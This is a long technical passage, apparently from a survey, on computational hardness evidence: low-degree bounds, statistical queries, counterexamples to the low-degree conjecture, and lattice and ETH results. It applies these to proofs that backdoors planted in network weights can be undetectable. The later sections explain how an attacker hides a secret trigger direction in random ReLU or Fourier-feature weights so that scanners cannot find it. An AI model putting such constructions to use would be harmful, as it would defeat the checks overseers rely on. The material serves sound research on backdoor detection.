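Mao's proof assumes that k is at most n^(1/2−ε) and treats small and large patterns separately. For patterns with up to 2√D vertices, it counts every possible graph. Each vertex then contributes a factor of at most 2^(2√D) from the number of graphs and at most n^(−2ε) from k²/n. The product is small as long as √D is much smaller than log n. Patterns with more than 2√D vertices have to be sparse, so the proof counts the ways to choose D edges instead. Their total contribution is already tiny at 2√D vertices and shrinks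 with each further vertex. This part needs D to be much smaller than (log n / log log n)². Under that condition the excess tends to zero, so no polynomial of that degree separates the distributions even weakly.

For a graph of a given size, adding up the contributions is better than relying on a condition about large n. With a million vertices and k = 100, the excess is about 0.00005 at degree 28, so the mean of the best polynomial shifts by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. By a rough count, the excess does not pass 1 until around degree 90.

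With no limit on the degree, the same sum gives the slow test's threshold. Mao shows that the full excess tends to zero when k is below (2 − ε) log₂ n. The total variation distance is at most half the square root of the full excess, so it also tends to zero, and even a slow test can't reliably detect a clique that small.

### Sparse PCA with Hermite polynomials

For Gaussian data, products of Hermite polynomials replace the products of edge scores. The first few polynomials, scaled to have mean square 1 under a standard Gaussian, are x, (x² − 1)/√2 and (x³ − 3x)/√6. The data are t samples of d numbers each, and the spike has strength θ and k non-zero coordinates.

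Start with patterns that involve one coordinate. If the spike uses that coordinate, its variance is 1 + θ/k, and (x² − 1)/√2 averages θ/(k√2). Multiply this polynomial over p different samples, and the average becomes (θ/(k√2))ᵖ. The spike uses a given coordinate with probability k/d, so the overall average is k/d times that. Now square it and multiply by the number of such products, which is d coordinates times about tᵖ/p! choices of samples. The contribution is

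(k²/d) × rᵖ/p!, where r = tθ²/(2k²).

Summing over p gives (k²/d)(eʳ − 1). If k is well below √d, this passes 1 when r is about ln(d/k²). The corresponding spike is θ ≈ k √(2 ln(d/k²)/t), which matches the threshold for diagonal thresholding, including the logarithmic factor. With d = t = 4,096 and k = 16, these patterns contribute 0.02 at θ = 0.18, 0.4 at θ = 0.5, 3.9 at θ = 0.72 and 186 at θ = 1.

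Patterns that link coordinates reproduce the threshold of ordinary PCA. The simplest multiplies the four entries of the table where two samples cross two coordinates. Its planted average is about θ²/d². Squaring this and summing over the roughly t²d²/4 such patterns gives a contribution of (tθ²/d)²/4. The sparsity k cancels, as expected for a test that ignores sparsity. Longer cycles through p samples and p coordinates contribute (tθ²/d)ᵖ/(2p). The sum over p stays bounded while θ is below √(d/t) by a constant factor, and diverges at √(d/t).

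These two families suggest that low-degree polynomials fail when θ is below both thresholds. Ding and colleagues bound the whole sum, including mixed patterns, when the number of samples is proportional to the number of dimensions. Up to logarithmic factors, the advantage stays bounded for every degree below about k²/(tθ²). Their guessing test has to guess roughly the same number of coordinates, so the lower bound and the best known algorithm give matching running times throughout the gap, and the same starting point for it.

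### From degree to running time

A polynomial of degree D in N numbers has at most about Nᴰ terms, so a computer can evaluate it in roughly that many steps. The low-degree conjecture is a converse: for natural problems with some noise, tests that take nᴰ steps do no better than polynomials of degree about D, up to logarithmic factors. By this rule of thumb, a bound that holds up to a degree slightly above log n, such as (log n)^1.1, is evidence that no polynomial-time test succeeds, and a bound up to degree n^0.2 is evidence that detection takes about exp(n^0.2) steps.

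An invented example shows why polynomial time corresponds to degree log n and not to a constant. Suppose the data are a million standard Gaussian numbers, and the attacker raises one of them, chosen at random, by 7. Checking the largest number is a very fast test, with an advantage of about 0.9. For a random signal plus Gaussian noise, Kunisky and colleagues derive a general formula for the squared low-degree advantage at degree D. It is the average of 1 + q + q²/2! + … + qᴰ/D!, where q is the inner product of the signals from two independently drawn secrets. Here q is 49 if both signals raise the same number, which happens once in a million draws, and 0 otherwise. This average exceeds 1 by 0.00005 at degree 1, 0.02 at degree 3, 2.6 at degree 5 and 22 at degree 6. A polynomial can imitate a maximum only by adding up powers high enough for the largest number to dominate, and in general they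 need to be about as high as the logarithm of the number of data points.

Eigenvalues need high powers for the same reason. The trace of a matrix raised to an even power q is the sum of the qth powers of its eigenvalues. Its qth root overestimates the largest eigenvalue in absolute value by a factor of at most n^(1/q). For a million vertices the factor is 2.7 at q = 14, which is about log n, and 1.1 at q = 140. The familiar tests therefore correspond to these degrees:

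| Test | Polynomial | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Counting edges | Sum of edge scores | 1 |
| Spread of vertex degrees | Sum over two-edge paths | 2 |
| Counting triangles | Sum over triangles | 3 |
| Largest eigenvalue | Trace of a high matrix power | A multiple of log n |
| Diagonal thresholding | Sum of high powers of sample variances | A multiple of log d |
| Searching for cliques of 40 vertices | Number of such cliques | 780 |

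For spectral tests, the connection is partly proven. Kunisky and colleagues show that a low-degree lower bound rules out a broad class of tests based on the eigenvalues of matrices whose entries are low-degree polynomials in the data. Moment methods and many message-passing algorithms also reduce to low-degree polynomials. Gaussian elimination, which solves exact linear equations, doesn't, and this is one reason the conjecture requires noise.

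The last row of the table also shows why the planted clique bound has to stop near degree (log n)². Above that degree, polynomials can implement exhaustive search, which takes about n^(log n) steps, so the bound is nearly as strong as possible.

### Statistical queries

Many published hardness results use another restricted kind of test, the statistical query algorithm. It submits a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives the function's average over the distribution, rather than individual samples. An adversary chooses the error in that average, up to about the error of an estimate from m samples. If the true average is 0.5 and m is 10,000, the answer can be off by 0.005. The algorithm is measured by the number of queries it makes, and each query can be any function of one sample, however slow to compute.

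Lower bounds for these algorithms usually come from the statistical dimension. It is based on how much the distributions produced by two random secrets overlap, beyond what both share with the null. The statistical dimension is the largest q for which this overlap averages at most 1/m even among the worst 1/q² fraction of pairs. An algorithm with reliable answers needs roughly q queries. The low-degree advantage depends on the same overlap, but it averages powers of the overlap instead of using the worst pairs.

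*Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* (Brennan, Bresler and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem that makes this resemblance precise. If a statistical query algorithm succeeds with far fewer than 2^(s/2) queries, each as accurate as m/3 samples would allow, then some polynomial of degree at most s² in 4ms samples has a mean that shifts by more than one null standard deviation. Conversely, if a polynomial of degree s does this with m samples, the statistical dimension is at most 2^(Cs) for some constant C. This converse limits the lower bound that the statistical dimension can prove, but it doesn't supply a query algorithm.

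The theorem requires that no function of very high degree can distinguish the distributions from just a few samples. Planted clique fails this condition because its data are a single sample, the whole graph. A single query for whether the graph contains a clique of size k solves the problem, although no low-degree polynomial does. Sparse PCA usually meets the condition, because a few samples reveal almost nothing. Brennan and colleagues also show that almost any problem that a few samples don't solve will meet the condition after a little noise is added, since noise weakens high-degree functions most. They show too that one-sample problems can be recast as problems with many weaker samples. A statistical query lower bound for a single graph or matrix is meaningful only after this recasting.

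The two methods can agree very closely. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) studies data in which a label depends on a d-dimensional input only through one hidden direction. Both methods predict that a fast algorithm needs about d^(k*/2) samples, where k* is a whole number that depends on how the label is produced, and a fast algorithm achieves this whenever k* is at least 2. In one example with k* = 4, a fast algorithm needs about a million samples in 1,000 dimensions, while exhaustive search needs about a thousand (leaving out constants).

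Their work also shows that a statistical query lower bound can mislead if it allows too few kinds of query. Earlier lower bounds covered only correlational queries, which multiply the label by a function of the input. If the label is the hidden projection times independent Gaussian noise, every such correlation is zero and the problem looks impossible. But squaring the labels first makes it solvable with a number of samples proportional to d.

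### Sum-of-squares

The low-degree method grew out of the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of convex optimisation problems that get larger and more accurate as their own degree parameter rises. Applied to a graph, each problem gives a guaranteed upper bound on the size of the largest clique, so a low enough bound certifies that no large clique exists. Certification is harder than detection, because anyone who could certify this for typical null graphs could detect a large clique by treating a missing certificate as a sign of one.

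*A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* proves that on random graphs the sum-of-squares upper bound on clique size stays at n^(1/2−o(1)) for every degree much smaller than log n, even though the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n vertices. The proof builds a false solution that low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish from one that came from a graph with a planted clique. This technique, called pseudo-calibration, contains the low-degree calculation. *The power of sum-of-squares for detecting hidden structures* (2017) generalizes the connection by proving that, for a broad class of planted problems, eigenvalue tests on matrices of low-degree polynomials match the guarantees of the large convex programs. It also proves nearly tight sum-of-squares lower bounds for sparse PCA.

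Low-degree and sum-of-squares lower bounds have given the same thresholds on natural problems so far, and the low-degree calculation is much shorter. But no general theorem turns one kind of bound into the other, so a low-degree bound alone doesn't prove that sum-of-squares fails.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is using a bound computed for the wrong null distribution. Planting a clique of 3,000 vertices in a million-vertex graph raises the number of edges by more than six standard deviations. But if honest graphs have edges with probability 0.5000045 instead of 0.5, they have as many edges on average as the planted graphs, and the single-edge contribution of 40 disappears. Two-edge paths still contribute about 360, so the clique remains detectable, but showing this takes a new calculation. Changing the null can also make detection easier, by introducing a difference that has nothing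 to do with the secret. Recalculating may be hard. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (Carpentier, Giancola and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard recipe requires a null with independent entries, because a null with structure of its own usually has no simple orthonormal polynomials. For random graphs, the paper instead uses polynomials that are nearly orthonormal when the signal is weak.

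Another mistake is to claim more than the degree supports. A bound for degree 3 rules out tests based on averages, pairwise correlations and three-way correlations. It doesn't rule out tests that take a maximum, as in the example of the million Gaussian numbers, or compute an eigenvalue. A bound for degrees slightly above log n covers these tests too, but it is evidence only that detection takes more than polynomial time. Claiming that finding a secret takes exponential time requires a bound at a degree that grows as a power of n. Such a bound exists for sparse PCA but is impossible for planted clique.

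Another mistake is to quote a bound for detection as the threshold for recovery, which means finding the planted structure. If a proposed structure is quick to check, as a clique is, recovery is at least as hard as detection, and it can be harder. Suppose that 100,000 of a million vertices have a 0.5003 chance of an edge between them, instead of 0.5. The total number of edges is then about four standard deviations too high, which is enough to detect the planting. But by a recovery bound that Carpentier and colleagues cite, low-degree polynomials can't locate the vertices until the increase in probability is roughly ten times larger.

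## How much a lower bound is worth as evidence

A low-degree lower bound is a theorem about polynomials. Extending it to every fast test requires assuming the low-degree conjecture, and a proof from July 2026 shows that the standard form of this conjecture is false. The lower bounds still hold, but it is now less clear what they imply about tests that aren't polynomials. Hardness claims based on planted clique or lattices don't need the conjecture, but this year's results on them have been mixed.

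### The conjecture and its conditions

Samuel Hopkins formulated the conjecture in his 2018 doctoral thesis. In the version for graphs given by Songtao Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, the null distribution is a random graph with a fair coin toss for each pair of vertices. The planted distribution can be anything that meets two conditions:

- Relabelling the vertices at random leaves the distribution unchanged, so no vertex has a special role that a test could know in advance.
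- The low-degree advantage stays bounded up to degree (log n)^(1+c), for some fixed c > 0.

Each pair of vertices in the planted graph then has a fixed chance ε of having its value replaced by a fresh coin toss. The conjecture is that, for every fixed ε between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time test can tell this noisy planted graph from a random one with both error rates tending to zero.

Such noise barely affects a planted clique. At ε = 0.1, a clique of 1,000 vertices loses about 25,000 of its 499,500 edges, and its effect on the edge count shrinks by a tenth. The noise disrupts secrets that depend on exact relations much more, and the noise condition exists to exclude those secrets.

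Useful scanners could exist even if the conjecture were true. A scanner that catches 95 per cent of backdoored models and flags 5 per cent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.9, but it wouldn't contradict the conjecture, because its error rates don't tend to zero.

### Secrets that depend on exact relations

The first section described a table of signs with a secret set of columns whose product is usually +1. Suppose the table has 1,100 rows and 1,000 columns, the secret set contains 500 columns, and the product is +1 in every row. Every polynomial of degree below 500 has the same average under the null and planted distributions, so low-degree polynomials have no advantage.

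Yet the problem is easy. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, each row becomes a linear equation, modulo 2, in 1,000 unknown bits that mark the secret columns. Gaussian elimination solves the equations in about a billion steps. In a table of random signs, the chance that some set of columns satisfies all 1,100 equations is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so a table with a solution was almost certainly planted.

Elimination needs about 1,000 equations that are all correct. If one equation in ten is wrong, a random set of 1,000 is entirely correct about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ tries, even when there are plenty of equations to choose from. In *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) describe how this sensitivity to errors led to the noise condition. Low-degree polynomials seem to tolerate noise, so researchers hoped they would do as well as every other test that does.

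Lattice reduction, a fast method for finding short vectors in a grid of points, exploits exactness in real-valued data. Suppose the data are points in d dimensions, Gaussian in every direction except a secret one, along which every point's component is a small whole number. Given d + 1 points, anyone can compute the coefficients that express the last as a combination of the first d. The same coefficients express the last point's unknown whole number as a combination of the others. If the data have enough digits, lattice reduction can recover the whole numbers from that relation, and they reveal the secret direction. This method also fails under a vanishing amount of random noise.

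### Codes that survive noise

An error-correcting code provides a counterexample that satisfies the noise condition. The code is a set of long bit strings, called codewords, that differ from one another in so many positions that a decoder can recover the original after some bits have changed. In suitable codes, any small group of bits in a random codeword behaves like independent coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials have no advantage in distinguishing the codeword from a random string. A fast decoder can still distinguish a corrupted codeword from a random string, because a random string usually differs from every codeword in many more positions.

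Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, used this idea to show that the symmetry condition is necessary. The decoder needs the position of each bit, and a random relabelling removes that information.

They also refuted Hopkins's original version for Gaussian data, in which the noise replaced a small fraction of the numbers and left the rest untouched. A single untouched real number has unlimited digits, so it can hold a great deal of information. They fixed this by adding a little Gaussian noise to every entry. They presented both results as clarifying where the low-degree method applies, and did not think the results undermined it.

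Buhai and colleagues got around the symmetry condition with Reed–Solomon codes, whose codewords are the values of a polynomial over a finite field. For example, the values of a random quadratic modulo 7 at any three points are independent and uniform, but they determine all the others. If the values at 0, 1 and 2 are 3, 1 and 4, the value at 3 must be 5. With polynomials of much higher degree, very large groups of values look random. To build the planted graph, they store the evaluation points and values in a few rows of its matrix, with each number spread over about log n bits, and then shuffle the vertices.

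Noise corrupts most of the numbers. With 20 bits each and ε = 0.1, only about 12 per cent of them have every bit correct. But some decoders can work even when most values are wrong, by returning a short list of candidate polynomials. To undo the shuffle, the test runs a decoder on every ordered choice of about log n rows, which takes n raised to a multiple of log n steps.

This refutes the version of the conjecture that ties degree to running time. The low-degree advantage is zero up to degree n^(1−O(ε)), so under that version detection should take nearly exponential time, but the test is only slightly slower than polynomial. It is still hopeless in practice, since n^(log n) is about 10¹²⁰ for a million vertices.

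Two other examples by Buhai and colleagues are closer to network weights. The first is a rectangular table whose rows and columns play different roles, as they do in a layer of weights, and there the same construction has a polynomial-time test. The second is a pair of distributions on square matrices with random eigenvectors and carefully chosen eigenvalues. No polynomial of degree up to about n^(1/3) separates the two distributions, but the largest eigenvalue does, even with noise. The earlier rule that a low-degree bound covers eigenvalue tests doesn't apply here, because it was for null distributions with independent entries and these entries are dependent.

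### The polynomial-time counterexample

Songtao Mao's counterexample meets every condition of the conjecture and needs no slow search. The planted graph comes from four steps.

1. Give each vertex a secret point, which is a string of bits whose length is a multiple of log n. Compute a longer string from it, in which every bit is a fixed polynomial of degree at most r in the bits of the point. Here r is a constant of at least 3.
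2. Draw a random rule that combines two of the longer strings into a single bit and is linear in each of them.
3. Join two vertices if the rule gives 1 for their strings.
4. Shuffle the vertices.

With well-chosen points, any small group of the longer strings is linearly independent, so any group of up to about (log n)^(r−1) edges behaves exactly like fair coin tosses. The low-degree advantage is therefore zero up to that degree.

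The test picks a multiple of log n vertices as anchors and √n other vertices, and records each other vertex's edges to the anchors as a bit string. It then extends each string with every product of up to s of its bits, and uses Gaussian elimination to check whether the √n extended strings are linearly dependent. In a random graph, they are almost always independent. In a planted graph, each original bit is a polynomial of degree at most r in the vertex's secret point, so each product is a polynomial of degree at most rs. The space of such polynomials has far fewer than √n dimensions when n is large, so the strings must be dependent.

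The test is robust because the strings are short. With 60 anchors and 1 per cent of pairs replaced, about 55 per cent of the strings are unchanged. These strings are still dependent, and adding the damaged ones can't make the set independent. The test takes about n² steps, no more than reading the graph.

The theorem applies only to very large graphs. In a more explicit version of the construction, a graph of a million vertices has secret points of 240 bits. Even with r = 3 and s = 1, the relevant polynomials form a space of about 2.3 million dimensions. The test has only 1,000 strings, so the argument guarantees nothing at that size.

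Songtao Mao suggests repairing the conjecture by excluding algebraic structure that a fast test can still detect after noise, but finding a natural condition that does this is an open problem. A condition that excluded everything a fast test can detect would make the conjecture trivially true and therefore useless.

### Could a trigger have this kind of structure?

Unlike these examples, a sparse spike in a random direction creates no equations among the table's entries that a rank test or a decoder could use. It only adds a little variance along one direction, its non-zero coordinates are a random set, and every entry has its own Gaussian noise. A clique on random vertices creates no such equations either. The counterexamples are therefore weak evidence that a fast test exists for either problem.

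But an attacker doesn't have to use a random direction. Songtao Mao's example has a Gaussian version, in which each hidden bit sets the sign of a number whose magnitude is random. The numbers in any small group are then independent and exactly Gaussian, yet a rank test on the signs detects the planting. So if a backdoor's secret is algebraic, a low-degree bound on its own is almost no evidence that the backdoor is hard to find, and a claim of hardness has to rest on a cryptographic assumption.

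CLWE, the problem of detecting a hidden periodic pattern along a secret direction in Gaussian data, is a borderline case. Without noise, the component along the secret direction is always a whole multiple of some spacing, and lattice reduction can find the direction. The problem appears to be hard only when noise blurs the pattern, so the hardness assumption includes the amount of noise.

Real weights may also violate the other conditions. A file of weights has a fixed order, and an attacker doesn't have to shuffle it. Training makes weights depend on one another, so the null distribution doesn't have independent entries. As the eigenvalue example shows, a low-degree bound against such a null wouldn't even rule out a test that computes the largest eigenvalue.

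### What follows from a low-degree bound alone

A low-degree bound directly limits only how much a polynomial's average can differ between two distributions. The polynomial can have the same average under both but take very different values, so a test could in principle tell them apart by using the polynomial in another way. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem with three theorems, all of which assume that noise is added to the planted data.

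The strongest result is about lists of n bits whose distribution doesn't change under any reordering. If the low-degree advantage, excluding the constant polynomial, tends to zero for degrees up to a large enough multiple of log n, the noisy planted list is statistically indistinguishable from the null, so no test works, however slow. The proof depends on this extreme symmetry, which makes the number of 1s the only useful information. A graph keeps much more information after its vertices are relabelled, and Hsieh and colleagues believe the theorem doesn't extend to graphs or matrices.

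The second theorem covers lists of Gaussian numbers and rules out tests based on symmetric polynomials of degree up to roughly log n / log log n. The third covers Gaussian matrices and applies to any connected pattern of fixed size, such as a triangle. For each position of the pattern, the matrix entries along its edges are multiplied, and these products are then added up. A low-degree bound implies that this sum has almost the same distribution under the null and the noisy planted distribution, so no test based on this sum alone can have more than a tiny advantage.

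Their example is a sparse spike added to a symmetric n × n Gaussian matrix. Suppose n is a million, the spike has n^0.4 (about 250) non-zero coordinates, and its strength is n^0.3 (about 63). Up to constants and logarithmic factors, exhaustive search needs a strength of about 16 and the known fast algorithms need about 250. In this range, the theorem rules out every test based on one pattern of fixed size. It doesn't cover patterns with about log n vertices, so it doesn't rule out eigenvalue tests or a search for the largest entry.

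These theorems are too narrow to replace the conjecture, so most of the case for low-degree bounds is their track record. Hsieh and colleagues list planted clique, planted colouring, dense subgraphs, spiked matrices and sparse PCA among the problems where the bounds match the point at which the best known algorithms stop working. But researchers built the noise-tolerant counterexamples specifically to break the conjecture, mostly with codes. Wein argues that low-degree polynomials capture the best available tools for problems of this style, so beating them would take a major breakthrough, if it is possible at all. He also warns against overconfidence. Researchers still use the method. *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (2026), from October, cites the refutation and proves new bounds of the same kind.

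That record is good evidence about a problem that resembles the ones on the list, but much weaker evidence about a distribution that someone designed to have a low-degree bound.

### Planted clique

A reduction from planted clique to sparse PCA does not rely on the low-degree conjecture. It makes the claim that sparse PCA is hard as credible as the planted clique conjecture, at least for the parameters the reduction covers.

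That conjecture has broad support. Besides the sum-of-squares lower bound, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of failed attempts to refute it and unconditional lower bounds for several other restricted kinds of algorithm.

The conjecture has several variants, and some of the differences do not matter. Ghosal and colleagues report that Hirahara and Shimizu (2024) found a search-to-decision reduction, which turns a fast detector of planted cliques into a fast way of finding them. Therefore, if finding the clique is hard, detecting it is hard too. This result removes the worry that detection might be easier than recovery for planted clique, as it was in the earlier example of a slightly denser community.

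Ghosal and colleagues also use the conjecture to build public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. They need a second assumption, that sparse linear equations modulo a prime are hard to tell from random ones when a small share of the answers are wrong. Gaussian elimination solves such equations when all the answers are correct. Building on a conjecture doesn't test it, but it gives cryptographers a reason to attack it. A polynomial-time attack broke an earlier scheme based on cliques in a modified random graph, so support for the standard problem doesn't necessarily extend to its variants.

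The encryption scheme needs much less than the full conjecture, since it would be enough for cliques of size n^0.001 to be hard to detect. But such cliques are larger than the natural ones only in graphs with more than 10⁴⁴⁰⁰ vertices, so a safer asymptotic assumption can be less relevant to networks of any real size.

Planted clique has two weaknesses as a basis for undetectability. Exhaustive search solves it too quickly for it to provide exponential security, and no theorem links the hardness of random instances to worst-case hardness.

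### Lattices in late 2026

The average-case hardness of CLWE is linked to the worst-case hardness of lattice problems. At suitable noise levels, even a fast detector that worked only on random CLWE data would give a fast quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vectors in every lattice, a problem that cryptographers have studied for decades.

These lattices are unstructured. Many deployed encryption systems instead use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic properties make computation faster. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks do not use this structure, so both kinds are equally hard to break with them.

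At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published an attack that does use the structure. It is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, which underlie the main US standards for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the algorithm runs in time n^(O(log n)) when the number of structured components is fixed and their size n grows. Exhaustive search for a planted clique has a running time of the same form, which is far below the exponential time cryptographers had expected for the lattice problems.

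The attack doesn't threaten current systems. CIRG estimates that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations for the smallest standard parameters. The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components, so the asymptotic speed-up doesn't directly apply to them. CIRG expects improvements soon, but whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real systems is an open question.

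Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream systems of either kind. Other results in the same collection strengthen the theoretical basis for unstructured-lattice cryptography. CIRG calls this meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices against quantum computers.

A fast quantum algorithm for unstructured lattices would be a more serious problem for CLWE. The worst-case guarantee relies on a quantum reduction, so it would imply nothing if quantum computers could solve the lattice problems quickly. A detector running on an ordinary computer would still need a classical attack. None of the quantum results in CIRG's statement is a fast algorithm for unstructured lattices.

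### Failing only at enormous sizes

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0, and many lower bounds in computer science rely on it.

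It is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A day later, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any multiple of n, with a computer-checked proof.

OpenAI's algorithm does not let anyone solve a practical 3-SAT problem faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the new method to help. A theorem that assumes ETH has lost its premise, but the running times people observe have not changed.

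Planted clique, sparse PCA and CLWE don't depend on ETH. However, CIRG mentions that others have used the refutation to build slightly subexponential classical attacks on structured lattices.

A Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input, after people had failed for decades. Decades without a human breakthrough are therefore weaker evidence of hardness than they used to be, and a thorough AI search that finds nothing is stronger evidence. There is now some evidence of this second kind for unstructured lattices. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they couldn't break and how much effort they spent. The same information about planted clique would help anyone judging a backdoor.

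### Ranking the assumptions

For a detector that runs on ordinary computers, a reasonable ranking from best to worst supported is:

1. Unstructured lattice problems, including CLWE with enough noise. They have a worst-case guarantee and a long record of attacks, and the recent AI search found no weakness.
2. Structured lattice problems. The classical attacks are still impractical, but the structure has proved to be a real weakness and better attacks are likely.
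3. Planted clique with cliques well below √n. The evidence is broad, but there is no worst-case guarantee, and the hardness is at most n raised to a multiple of log n.
4. Sparse PCA where a reduction from planted clique applies. It inherits the support for planted clique, but for exactly Gaussian data the main theorem covers only very sparse spikes.
5. A low-degree bound alone, for a random secret in independent noise. This is a good prediction based on similar problems, and a proof only against limited kinds of test.
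6. A low-degree bound alone, when the secret is algebraic, the planted data contain no noise or the null distribution has dependent entries. Known counterexamples cover all of these cases, so the bound is weak evidence against any test that it doesn't explicitly rule out.
7. A lower bound that assumes ETH. Its premise is false, so it needs a new proof from a different assumption.

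## From a planted problem to a statement about network weights

A hardness result about random data applies directly to a network if the network's weights are that data. Some simple networks meet this condition because they keep random starting weights in their first layer and train only what comes after it. Goldwasser and colleagues used two networks of this kind to give the first proofs that white-box detection of a backdoor can be infeasible. One proof assumes that planted clique is hard, and the other that lattice problems are.

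### Training on random features

Both networks are trained in two stages. The first stage draws t random functions of the input, known as random features, without using the training data. Each feature becomes a hidden neuron. The second stage uses the training data to fit a rule that combines the features into a yes-or-no answer.

The attacker follows the same method honestly, including the second stage, except that the features are drawn from a different distribution, which hides a secret direction. Anyone who knows the direction must be able to use it to change the features' values on almost any input, and it must be impossible for any fast test to distinguish samples of this distribution from samples of the honest one.

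The honest training method produces the null distribution, and the attacker's version produces the planted one. Goldwasser and colleagues require the two to be computationally indistinguishable for every training data distribution.

### ReLU features and sparse PCA

In the simpler network, each hidden neuron has d weights, one for each input coordinate, all drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The neuron computes the weighted sum of the coordinates and outputs it if it is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU). The network averages its neurons' outputs and outputs yes if the average is above a threshold, which is the only parameter that training sets.

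The attacker draws each neuron's weights with covariance I + θvvᵀ instead of I, where v is a secret direction with k non-zero coordinates. That is exactly the planted distribution in sparse PCA, so every term in one problem has a counterpart in the other:

| Sparse PCA | ReLU network |
|---|---|
| One sample | The weights of one hidden neuron |
| Number of samples t | Number of hidden neurons (the width) |
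| Dimension d | Number of input coordinates |
| Table of samples | First-layer weight matrix |
| Spike direction v | Secret key |
| Non-zero coordinates k | Number of input coordinates the trigger changes |
| Spike strength θ | Extra variance of the weights along the key |

The trigger adds a multiple of v to the input. Since the weights vary more along v than along other directions, the neurons' totals become more spread out. ReLU discards the negative totals and keeps the positive ones, so the average output rises and crosses the threshold.

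Detection is hard only if the spike is weak enough. Goldwasser and colleagues state the result for a spike of constant strength in a layer whose width is proportional to d, but this is too strong when k is a fixed power of d below √d. The minimum strength that diagonal thresholding can detect then falls towards zero as d grows, so this fast test eventually detects any spike of constant strength. Choudhary and colleagues state the assumption more carefully, requiring the spike strength θ to be much smaller than k√(log d / t).

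A weaker spike requires a larger trigger. The proof that the trigger works assumes inputs of length 1 and requires a trigger longer than 1/θ. For θ = 0.36, a trigger of length 3 is long enough, and it raises the average output from about 0.40 to 1.45 when the input is at right angles to the key. But the average output of random ReLU neurons is roughly 0.4 times the length of the input, so adding any vector of length 3 at right angles to the input raises it to about 1.26. Knowing the key therefore gives little advantage over adding a random vector of the same length.

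The model is also a poor classifier. In a master's thesis, *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, van Harskamp (2025) built it for a two-class toy task and measured about 55 per cent accuracy without a backdoor. Random noise lowered the backdoored model's accuracy about as much as the trigger did. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise this construction. It is useful as a proof that a layer of weights can hide a planted direction.

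### Why the output layer can't help a detector

The proof is a reduction from detecting the planted data to detecting the backdoor. Suppose that a fast detector has an advantage of 0.3 on complete networks. Given a table of t samples that may or may not contain a secret direction, we can use the detector to find out:

1. Use each sample as the weights of one hidden neuron.
2. Draw training data and run the second stage of training as usual.
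3. Give the complete network to the detector and repeat its answer.

The trained network is distributed exactly like an honestly trained one if the samples come from the null distribution, and exactly like a backdoored one if they come from the planted distribution. The procedure therefore distinguishes the two sample distributions with an advantage of exactly 0.3. Because training takes polynomial time, the procedure is a fast test for the planted problem. If no such test exists, the detector can't exist either.

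The output layer contains nothing that a fast test couldn't get from the first layer, even though training fits it to features that contain the secret. The second stage computes the output layer from the first layer, the training data and fresh random numbers, without using the secret, so a detector could do the same computation itself. This holds for any polynomial-time way of training the output layer, including methods designed to make the classifier robust, and also if the detector sees the training data.

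The argument fails if the attacker uses the secret in the second stage, or chooses the secret by looking at the data. For example, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes an attack on deep networks that takes its secret direction from the difference between two classes of training images. The reduction can't reproduce that step, because it receives samples whose secret is already fixed and independent of the images. The paper therefore only conjectures that its backdoor is undetectable.

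The planted secret stays hard to detect even if the first layer isn't frozen. Suppose an attacker plants a secret in the starting weights and then honestly trains every layer. Training is still a fast procedure that doesn't use the secret, so the final network is as hard to tell from an honest one as the starting weights were. But training changes the weights, and no theorem shows that the trigger still works afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this question open for both networks.

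### Fourier features and a periodic secret

The second network uses random Fourier features, an established way to approximate more expensive learning methods. Each hidden neuron again has d standard Gaussian weights g, but its output is a cosine,

cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where ⟨g, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the input's coordinates and b is a random number between 0 and 1. Training gives each cosine a weight in the output layer, and the sign of the weighted sum decides the class.

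Cosines are useful to an attacker because they change sign when ⟨g, x⟩ moves by a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Suppose the attacker has a secret vector ω for which ⟨g, ω⟩ is very close to a half-integer for every neuron. Adding ω to the input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the sign of the weighted sum and changes the classification. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the weighted sum is never extremely close to zero, where small errors in the flips could change the result.

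The problem of detecting such weights is a form of CLWE, which Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced. A CLWE sample consists of a standard Gaussian vector y in n dimensions and a number

z = γ⟨y, w⟩ + e (mod 1),

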